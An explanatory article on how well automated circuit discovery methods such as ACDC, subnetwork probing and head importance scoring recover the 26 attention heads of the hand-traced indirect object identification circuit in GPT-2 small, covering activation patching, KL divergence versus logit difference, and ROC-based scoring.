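# How well automated circuit discovery methods recover the GPT-2 small IOI heads

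## The task, the 26 heads, and how recovery is scored

A circuit is a small part of a language model's internal machinery that accounts for a particular behaviour. Finding circuits is central to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. The first circuits took a great deal of manual work to find, and several groups have since written algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Testing such an algorithm requires a behaviour whose circuit is already known. The usual choice is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this circuit by hand and found 26 components, called attention heads, that the model uses to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *CircuitKIT* (2026),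 which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, calls this task the most replicated in the field and still compares the output of six algorithms with the 2022 list of heads.

### The IOI task

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model has to predict the next word. For example, if John is the giver (the subject, S) and Mary is the receiver (the indirect object, IO), John's name appears twice and Mary's once, so the right completion is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first, and drew the names from a list of 100 English first names. Every word filled into a template is a single token, the unit of text that the model processes, so corresponding words have the same position in all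 sentences from that template.

GPT-2 small gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The standard measure of performance on the task is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. Softmax is exponential, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, and nearly all of the rest was on tokens that are neither name. Success on IOI therefore means choosing correctly between the two names, and the circuit does not have to explain why the model expects a name at that point.

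A three-step procedure solves the task: list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit does roughly this.

### Heads, nodes and edges

GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. For each input token, it maintains a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Every layer adds something to this vector, and after the last layer the model converts it into logits. Each layer has 12 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. Since IOI depends on comparing names at different positions, Wang and colleagues concentrated on the heads.

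At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives more attention to positions whose keys match better. It then sums the values at those positions, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers name a head by its layer and its index within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

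Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the input of any later component is a sum of earlier outputs. We can therefore draw the model as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a head or an MLP, and each edge is the contribution that one node's output makes to a later node's input. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version. Its edges start at the embeddings, heads and MLPs, and end at the query, key and value inputs of later heads, the inputs of later MLPs, or the final logits. Edges can skip any number of layers. Head 9.9, for instance, has 354 incoming edges, because the embeddings, 108 earlier heads and nine earlier MLPs can each contribute to its query, key and value inputs.

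Adding these up over the whole model gives 32,491 edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count 32,923 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The extra 432 edges amount to exactly three per head, which fits a graph that also has an edge from each head's query, key and value to its output. A circuit is a subgraph, specified coarsely as a set of heads or finely as a set of edges.

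### The seven classes

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes according to what the heads attend to and what their output changes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", copy in information about "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
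| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by a longer route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |
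| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |

When the model reaches the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend back to the first one. The induction heads attend to the word just after the first "John" ("went"), where the previous token heads have stored information about "John". Both groups record that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. At the last word of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads read this information and feed it into the queries of the name movers. The name movers copy whatever they attend to. They would otherwise attend to any earlier name, but the S-inhibition signal makes them attend mostly to "Mary".

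The evidence for the name movers is the most direct. Wang and colleagues simulated what each of these heads would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they separated the signal for which name is repeated from the signal for where that name first appears. Flipping the position signal moved the logit difference by a little over twice as much as flipping the name signal.

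Some heads fit their class more clearly than others. Wang and colleagues added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 after a follow-up experiment and call them "fuzzy" because their attention also spreads over other words. Of the eight backup heads, four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated one. Wang and colleagues chose these eight because their effect exceeded a threshold of 2% and they belonged to no other class, a selection they call arbitrary. In an answer key, though, every head counts the same. A method that finds every head except the eight backups recovers only 69% of the 26, and one that also misses the two negative heads recovers 62%.

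### Activation patching and ablation

Nearly all the evidence for the circuit, and nearly every automatic method, rests on one kind of experiment. Activation patching means replacing an activation (the output of some component during a run) with the activation that the same component has on a different input, and measuring how the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure, which for one IOI head goes like this:

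1. Take a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, such as the sentence about Mary and John.
2. Write a corrupted prompt, which matches it in form but removes the behaviour: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of head 9.9.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the saved one.
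5. Compare the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" with that of an undisturbed run.

If the logit difference falls, the head was supplying something that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, no name is repeated, and the patch removes both the identity of the names and the fact of repetition. If it only swaps the giver and the receiver, so that the second clause begins with "Mary", a name is still repeated, and a head that only detects that some name is repeated would look irrelevant. In both cases, the experiment can't detect components that handle what the original and corrupted prompts share, such as the grammar of the sentence. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, which they call the ABC distribution, and Conmy and colleagues used the same distribution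 in their automatic searches.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and see which component restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If an output needs two components, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour and reveals both, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough on its own, corrupting one changes nothing. The backup name movers create something close to this second situation, and most of the methods in the later sections patch in the corrupting direction.

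To trace which heads feed into which, Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, which changes a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen receiver and holds all other heads at their clean values. They began at the logits and worked backwards. Patching each head's direct route to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference for 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name movers, and greatly increased it for 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. They then looked for heads that act on the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Next they looked for heads that act on the S-inhibition heads' values, and continued back to the previous token heads in layers 2 and 4.

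Ablation removes a component's information, and the methods differ in what they put in its place. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, an arbitrary value, though later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes an average over many prompts. They averaged over ABC sentences from the same template, since an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that some name is repeated. Resample ablation, another name for activation patching, inserts the activation from one matched corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues preferred it because more interpretability projects had used it. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2022), who argue that zero and mean ablation push the model too far from the internal states it can reach.

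Ablation can also test a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and the share of performance that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. With all heads outside the 26 mean-ablated, GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. A circuit of 13 heads, without backups, negative heads or the three fuzzy ones, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. If an algorithm searches for a small circuit with the right output, there is no obvious reason for it to include all 26 heads when half of them nearly reproduce the score. Wang and colleagues included the backups because ablating all three name movers in the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, as other heads took over.

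### Logit difference and KL divergence

One of the two main ways researchers measure the effect of a patch is by the logit difference. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2024 survey, recommends this measure because it cancels out the effects of components that raise the logits of both names equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that it can also detect components with a negative effect.

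The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares complete output distributions. If P(x) is the probability that the full model gives to token x, and Q(x) is the probability from the circuit, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

Logit difference and KL divergence can give different results for the same circuit. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 49%, "John" 1.4% and all other tokens together 49.6%. A circuit halves the probability of both names, to 24.5% and 0.7%, and spreads the remainder over the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. The ratio of the two names is still 35 to 1, so the logit difference is unchanged and the circuit is perfect by that measure. The KL divergence is about 0.15, because the circuit has lost part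 of the model's tendency to produce a name.

Logit difference and KL divergence differ more seriously in how they treat the negative name movers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing both of these heads from the circuit raised its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07, well above the full model's 3.56. An algorithm that maximises logit difference would treat their removal as an improvement. KL divergence penalises departures from the model's behaviour in either direction, so an overconfident circuit also scores badly. Conmy and colleagues tried several metrics as the objective of an automatic search and judged KL divergence the least flawed. Their preference does not really contradict the advice in the two works on patching. A rise in logit difference is informative to a researcher who patches one head and looks at the sign of the effect, but an algorithm that deletes any component whose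 removal doesn't lower the score would discard that head.

### From a diagram of heads to 1,041 edges

Some automatic methods select heads and others select edges. Scoring the edge-selecting methods against the hand-found circuit requires a list of the circuit's edges. Conmy and colleagues derived this list from a diagram published by Wang and colleagues, which shows arrows between groups of heads. For each arrow, they added an edge from every head in the first group to every head in the second, through the query input or through the key and value inputs, as the diagram indicates.

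*Ioi official*, a documentation page for the AutoCircuit software library, shows the circuit's connections as the library reimplements them in code. Previous token heads feed the keys and values of the induction heads. Induction and duplicate token heads feed the keys and values of the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads feed the queries of all three kinds of name mover, which feed the output. The embeddings also feed several of the groups directly.

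Applied to the 26 heads, the rule yields 124 edges between heads, including 32 between the four S-inhibition heads and the eight backup name movers. The full circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the 32,923 in the graph, and most of the rest go to or from MLPs. Conmy and colleagues added all the MLP connections because path patching, as Wang and colleagues defined it, lets a signal pass through any MLP on its way between two heads. According to AutoCircuit's documentation, Wang and colleagues did not examine these interactions closely, and most of them are probably unimportant. The library also offers an alternative edge list that keeps only the first MLP. An edge-level score therefore depends heavily on how a method treats MLPs, and it can differ from a score computed on the 26 heads alone.

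Conmy and colleagues also measured how well their edge list performs the task. On 50 sentences from a single template, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 4.11. The 1,041-edge circuit reached 3.24 (79%), with a KL divergence of 0.44 from the full model. The answer key is an approximation, and Conmy and colleagues warn that it probably contains superfluous edges and lacks some important ones.

### True positives, false positives and the area under the curve

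Given a reference circuit, circuit discovery can be treated as a classification problem. A method selects which of the model's components belong to the circuit, and two rates describe how well its selection matches the reference.

- True-positive rate = reference components selected ÷ all reference components
- False-positive rate = other components selected ÷ all other components

For heads, the true-positive rate is the fraction of the 26 reference heads that a method finds, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of the other 118 that it wrongly includes. In the run that Conmy and colleagues chose to illustrate, their own algorithm returned nine heads, all of them correct, so its true-positive rate was 9/26, or 0.35, and its false-positive rate was 0. The true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, because picking 50 of the 144 heads at random would also find nine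 reference heads on average, but along with 41 wrong ones, for a false-positive rate of 0.35.

Most methods have a cutoff that determines how many components they include in the circuit. A strict cutoff gives a small circuit with few wrong components, and a loose one gives a large circuit that includes more of the reference components but also more wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cutoff varies from selecting nothing to selecting everything. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 1 if some cutoff perfectly separates the reference components from the rest and about 0.5 for a random ranking.

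In practice, researchers try a limited number of cutoffs and must decide how to join the scattered points they get. This choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the nine correct heads are the only result available. Besides its two corners, the curve then has one point, at a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.35.

Joining the points with straight lines gives a curve that climbs steadily from 0.35 to 1, so the area under it is the average of those two heights, (0.35 + 1)/2, or about 0.67. This amounts to assuming that, after the first nine, the method would add the remaining heads in random order. Pessimistic interpolation assumes the worst order, in which the method adds every wrong head before the next correct one. The curve then stays at 0.35 until it jumps to 1 at the far edge, and the area is 0.35.

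Conmy and colleagues used the pessimistic rule. Under this rule, an AUC below 0.5 doesn't mean that a method does worse than chance, since a method that returns no wrong heads gets only 0.35 here. The rule also rewards running a method at many cutoffs. If a looser setting of the same method returns 40 heads, 20 of them correct, it adds a point at a false-positive rate of 0.17 and a true-positive rate of 0.77. The pessimistic area then doubles to 0.70, while the straight-line area rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The two rules give closer areas with dozens of cutoffs, but with a handful they can differ by more than the gap between competing methods.

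False-positive rates over edges can make an inaccurate circuit look good. There are 31,882 edges outside the key, so a method that selects all 1,041 correct edges and just as many wrong ones has a false-positive rate of only 0.03. Its point on the plot is almost in the ideal corner, even though half of its circuit is wrong. Two AUCs can be compared fairly only if both are over edges or both are over heads, and the points on their curves are joined by the same rule.

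Some of the newest work uses simpler scores. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports the percentage of the IOI circuit's nodes that each method recovers when its circuit contains 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. This true-positive rate at a fixed size avoids the question of interpolation, but it can compare methods only at equal sizes, because a larger circuit from the same ranking never recovers fewer nodes. *CircuitKIT* measures the overlap between each algorithm's top-scoring heads and the canonical classes, and also tests what happens when those heads are patched or ablated.

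## ACDC, which removes edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the logits, and after each round of patching they decided which heads to examine next. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, also works backwards but automates these decisions. It starts with the whole model, tries removing each edge in turn, and keeps only the edges whose removal noticeably changes the output. Researchers still run ACDC on IOI. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses a version built on the AutoCircuit library.

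Conmy's *Automatic patching for discovering circuits* describes a prototype of ACDC that started with only the output and added an edge whenever patching that edge changed the logit difference by more than a threshold, which was 7% for IOI. The prototype found name movers, the S-inhibition head 8.6, and the connection from the previous token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5. The published algorithm instead starts with the full model and removes edges, and it uses KL divergence in place of the logit difference.

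### The algorithm step by step

ACDC needs a graph of the model, a set of clean prompts with matching corrupted prompts, and one number, the threshold τ (tau). It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the full model on the clean prompts and save its output distributions. Run it on the corrupted prompts and save the output of every node.
2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, so that each node comes before all the nodes that feed into it.
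3. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the saved corrupted value. Edges deleted earlier keep their corrupted values too.
4. Run the model on the clean prompts with these replacements, and measure the average KL divergence of its output from the full model's.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Go on to the next incoming edge, and after the last one to the next node, until no nodes remain.

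If G is the full model, H the circuit so far, and H′ the same circuit without the edge under test, ACDC deletes the edge when

KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

Patching an edge is more selective than patching a head. The input to head 9.9 is a sum of earlier outputs, so ACDC can corrupt what 9.9 receives from head 8.6 without changing what 8.6 sends elsewhere. A head remains in the circuit only if the remaining edges still connect it to the model's output.

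In an example with invented numbers, ACDC is testing the edges into the output at τ = 0.0575, and the circuit so far has a KL divergence of 0.120 from the full model. Patching the edge from head 9.9 raises the divergence by 0.090, to 0.210. This increase is more than τ, so ACDC restores the edge. Patching the edge from head 9.8 raises the divergence by 0.010, from 0.120 to 0.130. This increase is less than τ, so ACDC deletes the edge and starts the next test from 0.130. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC would have kept both edges.

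Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it can discard whole branches. Once it has deleted every edge out of a head, patching the head's incoming edges changes the divergence by exactly zero, so ACDC deletes them too. But wrongly deleting an edge near the output also removes the earlier heads that act through that edge, unless they reach the output by another route.

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC would accept a hundred deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.001, even though together they raise it by 0.1. Conmy noticed a related weakness in the prototype. If five heads each add 1 to an output and the threshold is 2, the search finds none of them, even though together they produce the whole output. This kind of automatic search works best when a few components have large effects.

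ACDC also makes only one pass, so it doesn't recheck an edge it kept early on, even if later deletions make that edge useless. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a variant that goes through the remaining components repeatedly until it can't remove any more. At each step, this variant checks whether the whole remaining circuit is still faithful to the model, so small losses of faithfulness can't accumulate unnoticed. The resulting circuit still depends on the order in which the variant tries the components.

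### Why the order of the edges matters

ACDC is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it bases each decision on the current circuit and never restores a deleted edge. Conmy and colleagues sorted the nodes from output to input, going from later layers to earlier ones. This leaves part of the order open, because heads in the same layer don't feed into each other and a node's incoming edges can be tested in any order.

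The simplest case where order matters is a pair of heads that can each produce the behaviour alone. Patching the first changes almost nothing because the second still produces the behaviour, so ACDC removes the first. Patching the second then breaks the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. If the order is reversed, ACDC keeps the first head instead, as Conmy and colleagues' test on a toy model illustrates.

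The order in which ACDC visits heads can matter even when their effects simply add up. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the circuit's output matches the model's, so it grows roughly with the square of small changes in the logits. Suppose five identical heads each push the logits by the same amount. Removing one raises the divergence to 1 unit, removing two raises it to 4, and removing three raises it to 9, so the first three deletions add 1, 3 and 5 units. If τ is 4 units, ACDC deletes the first two heads it visits and keeps the other three. A comparison with an answer key that listed all five would count the two deleted heads as misses, even though the five are interchangeable.

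Conmy and colleagues encountered the problem on a small two-layer model that continues repeated sequences of text. They got better results when they visited the heads of each layer in increasing order of index. The index is only a label, so there is no reason to expect the same order to be best for another model.

The most direct evidence on IOI comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They ran ACDC repeatedly at τ = 0.00398, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges. Only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one. About half of a typical circuit was therefore stable, and the other 180 or so edges came from a pool of 434 that appeared in some runs but not all. On average, the circuits ranked the correct name above the other on 90.75% of prompts, and Chen and colleagues report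 that reordering did not significantly harm the circuits' quality.

Replacing the corrupted activations with zeros made the problem worse. The average circuit then had 2,195 edges, of which 302 were common to all runs, and 6,951 edges appeared in at least one run. Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that a task has no unique circuit. The results also support the narrower conclusion that an edge from a single run may be there only because of the order in which ACDC tested the edges. Running several orders and keeping the edges they share would be an easy check. However, a head can stay in the circuit while its connections change, so the list of heads may vary less between runs than the list of edges.

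### Two runs on the IOI task

For the IOI experiments, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from one template, in which two people visit a store and one gives the other some milk. The corrupted prompts were ABC sentences, which have three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues had used 15 templates, so ACDC searched for the circuit behind a much narrower set of sentences.

ACDC's graph for IOI also represents each head as one node for the entire sentence, so ACDC can find the right head without showing at which word it matters. By contrast, in the hand-found circuit as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* implements it, the previous token heads are active only at the word after the first mention of the repeated name, the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second mention, and all the others only at the end.

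Conmy and colleagues illustrate a run with τ = 0.0575, in which they did not split heads into query, key and value inputs. Without this split, the graph has 11,611 edges, counted the same way as the 32,491-edge graph, and its smaller size helped the run finish in eight minutes. They also removed every edge that was not on a path from the input. This does not change the computation, because a node with no path from the clean prompt receives only corrupted values and outputs what it would on the corrupted prompt.

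ACDC returned nine heads, all of them among the 26. Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves on whether these include previous token heads. In Appendix F.2 they write that the nine heads belong to three classes (previous token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers) and are sufficient for the task. In Appendix F.3 they write that the circuit includes neither negative name movers nor previous token heads. An earlier version of the paper has the same contradiction.

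The three classes named in F.2 have two, four and three members, so the nine heads could be exactly those. But that circuit would have no duplicate token or induction heads, which in Wang and colleagues' account pass information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. If F.3 is right, the S-inhibition heads and name movers account for at most seven of the nine, so at least two must be duplicate token, induction or backup heads. F.3 fits the known mechanism better, and it also describes the previous token heads as gained by lowering the threshold. The text alone does not settle which section is right, but the overall score is the same either way.

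At **τ = 0.00398**, a threshold about 14 times lower, and with separate query, key and value inputs, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, or 1.3%. This larger circuit included previous token heads and both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but also many heads outside the reference circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The reference has 1,041 edges, so even if all 443 were correct, the true-positive rate over edges would be only 0.43.

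Chen and colleagues' circuits at the same threshold were smaller, averaging 353 edges. Part of the difference may come from how edges are counted, since the graph with 32,923 edges includes three additional edges inside each head.

The two IOI runs differ both in threshold and in whether each head's input is split into three. Splitting divides the effect of one edge among three, which makes each easier to delete. At the same threshold, the split graph would therefore tend to lose connections that the unsplit graph keeps. The comparison shows that a much lower threshold can bring in the negative heads, but not the exact threshold at which they appear. In the earlier version of the paper, ACDC at τ = 0.03 found previous token heads and numerous less significant heads, but still no negative name movers.

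None of these thresholds produced the 26 heads. The high one gave a short list with no wrong heads but missed most of the circuit, while the low one found more of the classes but also included heads from outside the circuit. Someone studying a new behaviour would have no known circuit to help them choose between the two. They also can't reuse a threshold from another task, since Conmy and colleagues used 0.05 for a circuit that predicts pronouns, 0.095 for one that completes Python documentation, and 0.5623 for an example with repeated text.

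### Why KL divergence instead of logit difference

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on IOI with logit difference as the objective, and this version did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. The reason is in the deletion rule. If F is the average logit difference, and a higher value counts as better, ACDC deletes an edge when

F(H) − F(H′) < τ

For a useful head, the left side is positive, so ACDC keeps the head if τ is low enough. For the negative name movers, the left side is negative (about −0.97 for the two together in Wang and colleagues' circuit), so ACDC removes them at any positive τ.

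KL divergence can register the loss of a negative head, but does not always do so. Suppose, in another invented example, that the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, and that deleting a negative head multiplies the odds of "Mary" by about 1.56 without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens.

- If the circuit still gives "Mary" 49%, the deletion takes her to 60% and raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.025. ACDC keeps the head at τ = 0.00398 and deletes it at τ = 0.0575.
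- If earlier deletions have reduced "Mary" to 38%, the same deletion brings her back to 49%. The divergence falls by 0.025, and ACDC deletes the head at any threshold.

The second case is more likely at a high threshold, when ACDC has already removed many heads that helped. Conmy and colleagues gave a similar explanation in the earlier version of their paper: to decrease the KL divergence, ACDC may remove components that harm performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists incomplete recovery of negative components as a limitation of the algorithm, along with sensitivity to the threshold.

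An obvious remedy is to ask the circuit to match the model's logit difference instead of exceeding it. ACDC would then delete an edge when

|F(H′) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ

Conmy and colleagues found this rule unstable. In an early run that maximised the logit difference, they saw values from 1.5 to 5.0, on both sides of the 3.55 they give for the IOI circuit. Whether a head looks useful under the matching rule depends on whether the circuit's logit difference is above or below the target at that moment.

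Suppose the target logit difference is 3.56 and removing an edge lowers the circuit's logit difference by 0.8. If the circuit is at 3.0, removing the edge takes it to 2.2, which is 0.8 further from the target, so ACDC keeps the edge at any threshold up to 0.8. If the circuit is at 4.5, the same removal takes it to 3.7, much closer to the target, so ACDC deletes the edge whatever the threshold. ACDC could therefore lose a name mover just because it reached that head while the logit difference was too high. Conmy and colleagues report that the rule led to inconsistencies between runs.

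KL divergence makes this problem less likely but doesn't eliminate it. An average logit difference can match its target even when it is too high on one prompt and too low on another. KL divergence compares the whole distribution on each prompt and is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. However, the negative head in the earlier example still looked harmful or useful under KL divergence depending on the state of the circuit.

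Conmy and colleagues also considered a rule that keeps any edge whose removal changes the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. In principle, this rule would catch the negative heads. But ACDC would no longer improve any quantity that one can measure on the finished circuit, which would make it hard to tell a good result from a bad one.

The case for KL divergence rests largely on these problems with the alternatives, and results on other tasks give it less support. On the Python documentation task, ACDC with logit difference returned 98 edges and recovered a supporting head, 1.2, that was missing from a 34-edge circuit found with KL divergence. KL divergence with a lower threshold also recovered that head, but in a circuit of 258 edges. On a GPT-2 small task where the model must complete a year with a later one, ACDC recovered all five types of component in the known circuit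 with only 68 of about 32,000 edges, using the task's own measure, a difference in probability, instead of KL divergence. The advantage of KL divergence is clearest in tasks like IOI, where some of the heads in the answer key work against the right answer.

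## Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Conmy and colleagues compared it with two older methods that rely on gradients, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as an internal value changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every component. Both methods come from outside circuit research. Subnetwork probing tests what linguistic information a model contains. Head importance scoring, abbreviated in the comparisons as HISP (head importance score for pruning), ranks attention heads so that engineers can remove the least useful ones.

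### Subnetwork probing as a language test

To find out whether a model represents, say, parts of speech, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, however, in which case its success reveals little about the model. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead leave the model's weights unchanged and search for a subset that performs the task when all other weights are set to zero. They add only a simple classification layer on top.

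Cao and colleagues tested subnetwork probing on BERT, a language model from 2018. On dependency parsing, which means identifying which word in a sentence depends on which, the subnetworks scored 86.9 and a conventional probe with one hidden layer scored 76.7. When they replaced all of BERT's weights with random ones, the subnetworks scored 39.8 and the probe 42.8, so the subnetworks' better result on the trained model did not come from a greater ability to learn the task from scratch. The results for part-of-speech tagging were less clear, because the subnetworks also scored slightly higher than the probe on the random model (71.5 against 69.2).

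The search assigns each weight, or each group of weights, a mask value z between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). A trainable number θ controls each mask value, and gradient descent adjusts all the θs to minimise

average task loss of the masked model + λ · R(θ)

where R(θ) is the expected fraction of masks that are not zero. The weight λ (lambda) sets the price of keeping a component. A small λ gives a large, accurate subnetwork, and a large λ gives a small one that may perform worse. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half, and then held it constant.

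### Training a nearly binary mask

A circuit needs masks of exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. The number of non-zero masks changes only in jumps, and with one mask per head GPT-2 small would have 2^144 possible combinations, far too many to try. Cao and colleagues used a solution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, which makes each mask a random variable called a hard concrete gate. At every training step, the gate gets its value as follows:

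1. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1.
2. Compute S = σ((ln(U/(1−U)) + θ)/β), where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant called the temperature.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, by computing 1.2·S − 0.1.
4. Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

With θ = 0 and β = 0.5, a draw of U = 0.2 gives a gate value of exactly 0, U = 0.5 gives 0.5, and U = 0.8 gives exactly 1. The stretching in step 3 makes exact zeros and ones possible, because a sigmoid alone never reaches either. At θ = 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. At θ = 3, it is exactly 1 in about 86% of draws, and at θ = −3 it is exactly 0 just as often.

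The probability that a gate is nonzero is σ(θ − β·ln(0.1/1.1)), and R(θ) is the average of this probability over all gates. Gradient descent can reduce R(θ) because it changes smoothly with every θ, whereas a plain count of open gates does not. During training, the penalty pushes every θ down, and the task loss pushes up the θ of any component whose absence hurts performance.

Some gates may still have intermediate values at the end of training, so the last step is to round them. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which applies the method to individual weights, does this with a threshold. A gate that settled at 0.6 passed on 60% of a component's signal during training but passes on all of it after rounding, so the rounded circuit can perform differently from the masked model that gradient descent optimised.

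### Three changes for circuit discovery

Conmy and colleagues first removed the classification layer. GPT-2 small already predicts the next word, so IOI needs no extra classifier.

Cao and colleagues had trained the subnetwork to give the correct label a high probability. On IOI, this objective would reward removing the negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues instead used KL divergence as the loss, as in ACDC, and also ran a version with the logit difference.

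The third change concerns what a closed gate puts in place of a component. In the original method, closing a gate moves a component's output towards zero. In the adapted version, the gate acts on activations instead of weights and mixes the clean activation with the corrupted one:

activation passed on = z · C(x) + (1 − z) · C(x′)

Here C(x) is the component's output on the clean prompt and C(x′) is its output on the corrupted prompt. With z = 1 the component works normally, with z = 0 its output is replaced by C(x′), as in activation patching, and with z = 0.25 its output is one quarter C(x) and three quarters C(x′).

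The coefficient λ has a role similar to ACDC's threshold τ. If each of the 144 heads had one gate, closing a gate would lower R by about 1/144. At λ = 1, this would reduce the total loss as long as the KL divergence rose by less than about 0.007. At λ = 8 the limit would be about 0.056, close to the higher of the two ACDC thresholds in the previous section. As with τ, the method does not determine the right value. On a task with repeated text, Conmy and colleagues trained masks at 32 values of λ, from 0.01 to 250.

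Unlike ACDC, subnetwork probing adjusts all the masks together, and a gate that closes early in training can reopen later, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which components are visited. It can still miss redundant components, because the penalty favours closing one of two interchangeable heads. On Conmy and colleagues' toy model with two such heads, subnetwork probing kept only one, as ACDC did, and also kept several unnecessary nodes.

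A flexible mask can also produce behaviour that the original network doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues checked for this on the repeated-text task, using a variant of Cao and colleagues' random-model test. They scrambled a trained network's weights and searched the scrambled network for a circuit that reproduced the original network's output. Every method came much closer to that output on the intact network. However, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring with zero ablation also made progress on the scrambled one, as did subnetwork probing with corrupted activations to some extent. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

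### Head importance as a gradient

Head importance scoring began with the question of whether models need all their attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Only eight of the 96 removals in one part of the model changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight improved it.

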